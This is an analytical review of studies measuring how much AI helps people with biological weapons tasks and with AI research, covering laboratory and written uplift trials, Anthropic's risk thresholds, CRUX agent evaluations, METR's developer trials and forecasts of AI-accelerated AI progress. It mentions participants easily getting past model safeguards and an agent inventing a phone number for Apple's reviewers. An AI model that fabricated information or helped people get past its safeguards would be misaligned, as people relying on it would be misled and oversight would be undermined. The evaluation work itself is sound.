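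The institute also asked about the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 caused by people, by accident or on purpose. It counted any outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, and their median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

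A fall of only a third is reasonable despite such a large error, because the trial tested beginners with 2025 models, while the forecast also covered later models, experts and laboratory accidents. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so forecasters differed from one another far more than they changed their estimates after seeing the results. That range narrowed in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results, and some may simply have moved towards the majority.

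If a repeat of the trial found that 5% succeeded without AI and 25% with it, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. Most did not expect such a result soon. In the second survey, the median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. They made these predictions before SecureBio and RAND published their analysis of the models' mistakes.

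### The ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran an earlier, much smaller experiment. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab and gave five of them ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet. All ten attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria, and each could try twice.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had completed it. A final test confirmed that three people with AI and two without it had made the intended product. These small differences are weak evidence that AI helped. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least as favourable to AI about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck,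 so the totals do not show what either group could have done without that help.

The pilot was more useful for showing how AI advice can fail. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The final version used text and seemed to avoid this problem, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

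*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that such studies should focus on how AI helps or misleads people, because people and tasks vary too much for a formal significance test to make sense. Active Site's trial supports part of this argument, since the problem with DNA assembly showed up in the notebooks and conversations but not in the headline result. But an official who must decide whether a model is too dangerous to release also needs an estimate of how much it helps, which a study of ten people cannot provide.

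The Los Alamos researchers also considered it impractical to run such an experiment for every new model. They proposed using one or more large trials to find exactly where AI helps, then building cheap tests of those points for later models.

### What regular trials would take

In a post for METR, a member of the trial team recommended running trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Companies would keep using quick tests for each release, and the trials would show whether those tests predicted what people could actually do.

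This schedule depends on a company being able to act on bad trial results after release. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers helps attackers more than expected, the company can strengthen its safeguards. It cannot do so for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The post acknowledges that the approach does not work for releases that nobody can reverse. A developer of open-weight models would therefore need the trial results before release.

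The shortage of skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting participants. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a written test of biology research skills, at $2.9 million, and that of the Virology Capabilities Test, which Reflection AI used to assess Beam, at an estimated $0.4 million. Two trials a year at the trial's price would cost $3.8 million, which AI companies could easily share.

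The post says that most of the cost is fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once people have been recruited. That is true if everyone in the AI group can use every model, as in 2025, but the trial could then only measure the models' combined help. To measure the help from two models separately, researchers would have to recruit more people or split the AI group in half, and the smaller groups would make a small effect even harder to detect.

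Repeat trials also need enough participants. The post gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that future trials might find. A trial as large as the first would detect that rise from the internet group's 6.6% success rate about four times in five. But if the forecasters are right and the AI group's success rate reaches only 11% by 2030, trials of that size would usually find no significant effect, even though AI had raised the success rate by two thirds. Larger trials would help, as would combining the results of several trials that used the same tasks.

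Beginners are only one source of danger, but trials with teams of experts will be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define. The post also warns that a trial can underestimate how much AI helps, since people take time to learn to use a model and others may later build tools that make it more helpful. Companies should therefore develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. The filters that block dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waited for an alarming result would have to release the model unprotected or delay it.

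Nobody appears to have published a completed wet-lab trial of beginners with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still cites Active Site's trial as its laboratory evidence on how much AI helps beginners. Reflection AI reported in November that it was in the early stages of wet-lab trials for models more capable than Beam, and Active Site has said it is committed to repeating its own trial. Active Site's first trial ended in August 2025, so two more would have been due by now on a six-month schedule.

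## Biology studies done on paper and screen, with beginners and experts

Most studies of whether AI helps people misuse biology involve no laboratory work. Researchers ask people to answer hard questions, analyse data or write a plan, with or without AI, and grade the results. These studies usually find more uplift than Active Site's laboratory trial did, mainly because AI can produce everything the researchers grade, while in a laboratory a person still has to carry out its advice by hand.

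Graders can give marks for a written plan even if it contains an error that would stop a virus culture from growing in the lab. One person can answer dozens of questions in the time a single experiment takes, so a small written study can produce a statistically clear result.

### Beginners who outscored experts

The largest gain comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. The researchers tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of tasks. Everyone could search the web. In the AI condition, participants could also consult several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Active Site used the same generation of models, so better models cannot explain why the two studies'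 results differ.

Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one long task, with or without AI, and the longest tasks had a limit of 13 hours.

AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. That is a large gain, about 3.5 times, although beginners with AI still got most answers wrong. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer.

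| Task set | Beginners with AI | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Beginners without AI 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Beginners without AI 10.4%, experts 31.0%, average model alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, best model alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Best model alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Average model alone 10.7%, best model alone 21.1% |
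| Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | Beginners without AI 58.2% |

Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The comparison favoured the beginners, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The short-answer results also come from ten people who each answered many questions. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better at using AI than most beginners.

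Long-Form Virology was the only task set on which AI did not help. Everyone who attempted it received the published paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed the need to search the literature. If so, part of AI's advantage on the other tasks came from finding the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

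Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. But they inferred this from what participants wrote about their work, so anyone who met a refusal and did not mention it would count as having had no difficulty.

### When the AI does better alone

On most of the tests with available data, the best model scored higher alone than beginners did with its help. On the molecular biology test, beginners would have got nearly twice as many questions right if they had copied that model's answers. About 83% of participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

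The comparison is slightly unfair to the beginners, because they could not know in advance which model would do best. They matched the average model on the pathogen test and beat even the best one on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with AI helps on open-ended problems. But a few participants had found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, which may explain part of the result.

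An uplift study measures a model together with the people who use it. If those people prompt it badly or ignore good answers, the study can find little uplift even from a very capable model. Researchers should therefore also test the model alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, and include some users who are practised at using it well.

Beginners who used AI still could not reliably judge its advice. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without AI. A confident mistake can waste weeks in a laboratory, whereas on a written test it loses a mark.

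### What RAND and OpenAI found in 2024

Two earlier studies, both published in January 2024, found little or no uplift. RAND gave 12 teams of three people up to 80 hours each, spread over seven weeks, to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two AI models, which RAND did not name. On average, plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and none of the plans was likely to work. The models often refused to help, so the study partly measured their safeguards.

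OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of the experts and half of the students also had GPT-4. The experts' version was a research model that would answer risky questions. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant. But with about 25 people in each of the four groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if it was large, at about 0.8 standard deviations.

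These studies provide little evidence about current models, because models have since gained the ability to search the web, work through long problems and interpret images. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that includes images, compared with 22% for experts.

Few developers published similar studies over the following year. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found a trial from only one, Anthropic. Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the notable uplift in Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

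### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has also tested people who already know a lot of biology, and publishes the results in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. In one series of trials, biologists with PhD-level training used versions of Claude without its usual safeguards to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

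| Who wrote the protocol | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 (5.6 in a later system card) |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 4.0 |

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic decided that an average score more than twice that of the internet-only group, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of growing capability. The biologists with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the internet-only group and averaged 5.8 critical failures, so they reached neither threshold. But the groups were small, with ten people using Opus 4.5 and 11 using only the internet. If one of the ten had scored about ten percentage points higher, the group would have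 reached the first threshold. A decision about safeguards should not depend on a margin that small, and Anthropic weighed this result alongside other tests.

In the 2026 Mythos Preview trial, six biologists used only the internet, ten used Opus 4.6 and 12 used Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, but Anthropic reports that nobody produced a complete one. The best protocol had two critical failures. Five protocols that the model wrote alone had between three and five failures each, so the biologists added nothing on average.

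An average of 4.3 failures would have reached the second threshold from the Opus 4.5 trial, but Anthropic had since lowered it to 1.8 failures. There is a good argument for the stricter threshold, since a protocol with four fatal errors is useless as it stands. Anthropic had also warned that it might revise the old threshold. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model has triggered a warning if the company changes the threshold between models.

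The average number of failures can also make progress towards a workable protocol look slower than it is. If each of the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent of the others, about one protocol in 800 would have no failures when the average was 5.6, about one in 140 when it was 4.3, and about one in seven when it was 1.8. The drop from 5.6 to 4.3 would make a fully correct protocol about six times as likely, but the chance would still be below 1%. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent.

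In a separate trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged no plan to be both highly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They found the overall results similar to those for earlier models.

### What the newer system cards add

Anthropic's lists of tests for Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 do not include the virus protocol trial, so Anthropic seems to have stopped running it just as the models became more capable. For Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic instead formed five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of their attack plans, but every plan had critical gaps.

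The clearest sign that AI might replace rare expertise came from an exercise in which biologists paired with AI experts had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. However, general microbiologists would take the top two places one time in five if the six teams finished in random order. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team worked without AI to test that estimate.

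Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with three general teams and two specialist ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the specialists scored slightly higher this time, but the graders could not reliably tell whether a plan came from a general or a specialist team. Together, the two exercises suggest that AI narrows the gap between general biologists and specialists, though 11 teams are too few to show by how much.

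Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, along with a general version that has stronger biology safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's results from two further planning exercises with 16 participants each. Most participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but no plan had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden leap.

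Anthropic has two such thresholds. It treats its recent models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known biological or chemical weapons. The higher threshold concerns new weapons, and Anthropic judges that none of these models has crossed it. It said this judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

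The wording of the higher threshold has changed too. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model would cross it by "significantly" helping such attackers. The company acknowledged that many models already met the literal wording by making people more productive. For Mythos 5.1, the threshold required a model to stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists. The new wording describes the danger more precisely, but a model can now give attackers considerable help without crossing the threshold.

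*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but notes that the conclusion may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts. Only three of them rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated its help at zero. The assessment also criticises Anthropic for not disclosing any independent check of its judgement on biological and chemical risks.

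### Whether experts or beginners matter more

Some biosecurity researchers think these trials should concentrate on experts, because a trained biologist may need only one missing piece of knowledge, while a beginner needs help with almost everything. Experts can also ask better questions and notice bad answers. Anthropic's testers found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried them into their later work. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts' accuracy rose more than three times as much as the students', although chance could explain that difference.

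History provides some support for testing experts. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its attempts at biological attacks failed, and it killed people with nerve gas instead. A group like that might need only better technical advice to succeed. If experts benefit first, a trial with experts would also give earlier warning than one with beginners.

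The reply is that there are far more beginners. Suppose there were 1,000 untrained people for every trained biologist, and the same small share of each group wanted to cause a pandemic. If AI raised the experts' chance of success by 10 percentage points, a rise of 0.01 points among beginners would produce as many extra attacks. That is one extra success in 10,000 attempts, too few for any practical trial to detect. If this argument is right, trials with beginners could keep finding no effect while the danger from beginners grew.

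But the argument assumes that beginners are as likely as experts to make a serious attempt. Most beginners would first have to find a laboratory, equipment and materials, which many experts already have. Experts might also do more damage when they succeed.

Top experts may not be the right people to study either. Anthropic found that specialists could already write largely feasible plans for a catastrophe without relying on AI for expertise, so a model can add little beyond speed. People with some training but important gaps in their knowledge probably have the most to gain, and Anthropic's trials with PhD biologists who had no background in weapons or defence come closest to testing this group.

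Those trials all ended with a written plan. No published wet-lab trial appears to compare experts with and without AI. Such a trial would be hard to run because experts differ so much from one another. Researchers could reduce that problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, then comparing that expert's two results.

### What to conclude when paper and laboratory results differ

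The gap between written and laboratory studies is probably real. If beginners get 5% of answers right without AI, Zhang and colleagues' interval means that AI makes them between 2.4 and 5.3 times as accurate. Active Site's interval for a typical laboratory task ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times the success rate without AI, so the two intervals barely overlap. Part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks, especially because some laboratory tasks were so easy that their success rates could not have tripled. The results do not contradict each other, because a person needs both a workable plan and the skill to carry it out, and written studies test only the plan.

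Suppose AI raises the chance of having a workable plan from 5% to 50%. A beginner who can carry out a workable plan one time in ten would then succeed 5% of the time instead of 0.5%. A trained biologist who can carry it out six times in ten would succeed 30% of the time instead of 3%. The written study would show the same large gain for both. A laboratory trial with 75 people per group would usually miss the difference among beginners but would almost certainly detect it among trained biologists.

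A large gain on paper is therefore stronger evidence of danger from trained people than from beginners. If beginners show a large gain, that is a reason to run a laboratory trial and start preparing defences, but not to assume that most beginners could succeed. If capable users get little help from a model on paper, that is good evidence that it would not help them much in a laboratory. A laboratory trial that finds no effect is reassuring only if it was large enough to detect one, and only about the models and people it tested.

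## Tests of whether AI can speed up AI research

Biology trials measure how much AI helps with one kind of harm. Tests of AI research ability matter more broadly because AI might speed up its own development. If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, each version would help build the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Models could then change so fast that those tested in a trial as slow as Active Site's would be several generations old by the time the results came out.

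In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan argued that his framework for understanding AI is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He takes the possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it". The AI Futures Project expects one, so both camps want to know how close it is, as they said in their joint article in Asterisk.

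### An app on Apple's store as an early warning

Most tests of AI research ability give an agent a number to improve, such as how quickly a small model trains, and have a program check the result. Agents now do very well on these tasks and have beaten human experts at some. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues object in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that companies can train their models on any task precise enough for a program to grade, so a high score may reveal little about messier work. Benchmarks can also make a model look worse than it is, because an agent that could have finished a job may get stuck on a website's CAPTCHA and score zero.

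An open-world evaluation instead gives an agent one or a handful of long, realistic tasks. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers then read its logs closely to see what it did. They want to know what AI can do at its best, even if it is expensive, because an ability that requires favourable conditions today may soon be common. Kapoor and Narayanan run these evaluations through CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which began with 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry, with a range of expectations about AI's future.

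In the first CRUX experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, it had to sign the app, put a privacy policy on a web page, fill in Apple's forms and get through Apple's review. It succeeded after making two errors. It forgot where to find the right login details, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A person had to correct one of these errors.

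The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking the app's status. A spammer who found a cheaper way to check could submit 1,000 apps for about $25,000. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result a month before publishing it, and warned that app stores might soon receive thousands of submissions from agents.

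The experiment gave early warning on a small scale, identifying a specific problem and a company that could prepare for it. One success was enough, because a spammer can tolerate many failures. Apple heard about the capability only a month before the public did. Because the agent used a model that was already on sale, a spammer with the same idea may have found it at least as early as Apple did.

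### Research questions with unpublished answers

The next CRUX experiment tested whether agents can do open-ended AI research, where nobody can specify in advance what a good answer looks like. Some developers had already tried to test this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, and at least two systems had a paper that met the standard for acceptance. But conference reviewing is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If ten papers each have a 20% chance of acceptance, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be accepted.

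Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues introduced a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave an agent the main research question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agent could not have memorised the findings or looked them up. The researchers who wrote each paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

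Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, using a general-purpose agent program called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate computing budget. They could browse the web, delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The team granted the sixth day as an extension because both agents had finished with drafts that fell short of their own standard.

| | "Personas" paper | "TabPFN" paper |
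|---|---|---|
| Research question | Can researchers measure and control a chatbot's personality traits by changing its parameters? | Can a detector warn users when a model that analyses tables becomes less accurate on new data? |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

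### Good engineering and poor judgement

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

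Problems began when those ideas ran into difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs. The most damaging was poor judgement about what counts as publishable research. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected them all within 14 hours, and concluded that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

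The agents were also uncreative when a research design fell short. In the agents' own review process, the AI reviewers never recommended accepting a final draft and raised many of the same problems as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents made small corrections throughout, but neither backtracked by abandoning its approach and starting again, even though the TabPFN agent had more than four days left when it rejected its last idea.

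The agents also managed their resources badly. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Finally, they lost track of their instructions as the days went by. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

The AI reviewers' consistent rejections may matter for future progress, because a company can use a program that reliably recognises good research to train agents to produce better research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

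### How much two rejected papers can show

A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the agent might have done better on another attempt or with better software. The collaborators' median estimate was that a paper had a 30% chance of earning at least a "weak accept". If that was right for each paper, both would fail about half the time, so the two rejections alone are weak evidence that agents cannot do such work. The logs are more informative because they show the same mistakes in run after run.

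Kirgis and colleagues tested whether OpenClaw was to blame by repeating the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were still too small to settle the question, and it contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

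The team lists other limits. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. One of the five core researchers had co-written the TabPFN paper and also reviewed the agents' work. The original authors had months and far more computing power, although the agents did not use all they had. A software bug wiped part of the agents' working memory 14 times in one run and five times in the other. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Outsiders who test the public version may therefore underestimate the abilities available to Anthropic's own staff.

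The team's beliefs could also have influenced the results. Some of its core members, including Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for thinking runaway superintelligence is unlikely, and they had to choose the papers, set up the agents and interpret the logs. Their collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became fixed on an early idea. The team says in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that it would like "adversarial collaborators" in the core team for later evaluations. That would help, since an AI sceptic might give up on improving an agent sooner than someone who expects it to succeed.

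These results are also becoming outdated. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models. A change in the grades over time would be more informative than the first two rejections.

### Programmers who will not work without AI

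An agent that cannot complete a research project alone may still make researchers much faster. An uplift study can measure this, and METR ran one with programmers in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly assigned 246 tasks from their own projects to be done with or without AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. According to Fortune, the slowdown surprised METR's researchers as much as the developers.

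The result applied to experts working on code they already knew well, using tools that are now badly out of date. It still matters mainly because it showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time, the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both intervals included zero, running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the original developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

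METR considers these estimates unreliable because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

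Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each, saving 31% of the total time. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

Random assignment cannot correct this error, because it covers only the people and tasks that enter the trial. The error also grows as AI improves, because more people refuse to risk working without it, until the trial consists mainly of people and tasks that AI hardly helps. The trial could then find almost no effect even if AI had transformed the job. Programmers who have not written code unaided for a year may have become slower at it, which would cause a smaller error in the other direction.

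Agents also make speedup harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent completed their task, so they could not say how long the task had taken. Others used AI to attempt work they would not otherwise have started, and comparing completion times cannot measure the value of that work.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, tasks that participants cannot choose, and trials that assign each person to work with or without AI throughout. The last design would stop people from holding back tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. A trial could also compare the newest AI with last year's. People would probably be more willing to join, but the trial would measure only the improvement since then.

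Trials can no longer measure coding uplift well, which is a problem for forecasters. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project named uplift at AI companies, meaning how many times as fast programmers work with AI, as their favourite basis for predicting when AI will automate programming. They estimate how long the uplift minus one takes to double, and extrapolate. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work five times as fast in 18 months. If the true figure today is 1.1, they will work only 1.8 times as fast, so the forecast depends heavily on today's figure.

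### How the AI Futures Project reached its forecast for 2027

In November 2026, METR published a different kind of evidence, gathered during 11 weeks its staff spent at Anthropic with unusual access to the company's private data. They examined test results for released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

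METR used an Anthropic index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the tests in other ways, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026.

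Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. The same figure follows if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is about 1.7. The table shows how the figure changes with METR's other estimates of the total speedup and with a smaller share for AI.

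| Total speed of progress | If AI explains half of the acceleration | If AI explains 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 times | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.9 times | 1.95 | 2.5 |

The figures in the table range from almost no speedup from AI at the top to progress about 2 to 2.5 times as fast at the bottom. The AI Futures Project's figure is a reasonable central estimate, but METR's data are compatible with a wide range of other figures.

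A speedup of 1.7 would be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Everyone who wrote the update now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. They define this, roughly, as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

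Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives an estimated date before the end of 2027, while extending the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. The main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027, or a later date if it also assumes a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026.

### Where the forecast is weakest

Several methods produce similar dates, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they depend heavily on the same information. Some use METR's estimate directly, and others use what Anthropic has published about its own staff. If Anthropic is unusual, or METR's estimate is too high, many of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

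The adjustment to the main model also deserves suspicion. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. This makes sense if the model describes automation correctly and events took an unlikely course, but a surprise that large is also a reason to think the model is wrong. The team could not firmly establish what had gone wrong with it. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions.

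Readers cannot check the most important step, METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration came from AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Better training methods, rather than AI assistance, may have raised the scores. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025, but that they matter less now.

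The index also consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers. Kapoor and colleagues say these are the tasks companies can most easily train models for. The CRUX agents failed at a different kind of research, so the index could rise twice as fast without the models' research judgement improving twice as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the effect on researchers must be much larger than a doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI progress comes from computing power and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where these matter equally,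 improving methods three times as fast with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for smaller effects and for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates an uplift of perhaps tenfold.

This is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff report informally. But METR's 2025 trial showed that staff reports are poor confirmation. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty of judging one's own uplift. The calculation depends on how easily extra labour can make up for a lack of computing power. If labour can do this only up to a point, no amount of it would double the pace.

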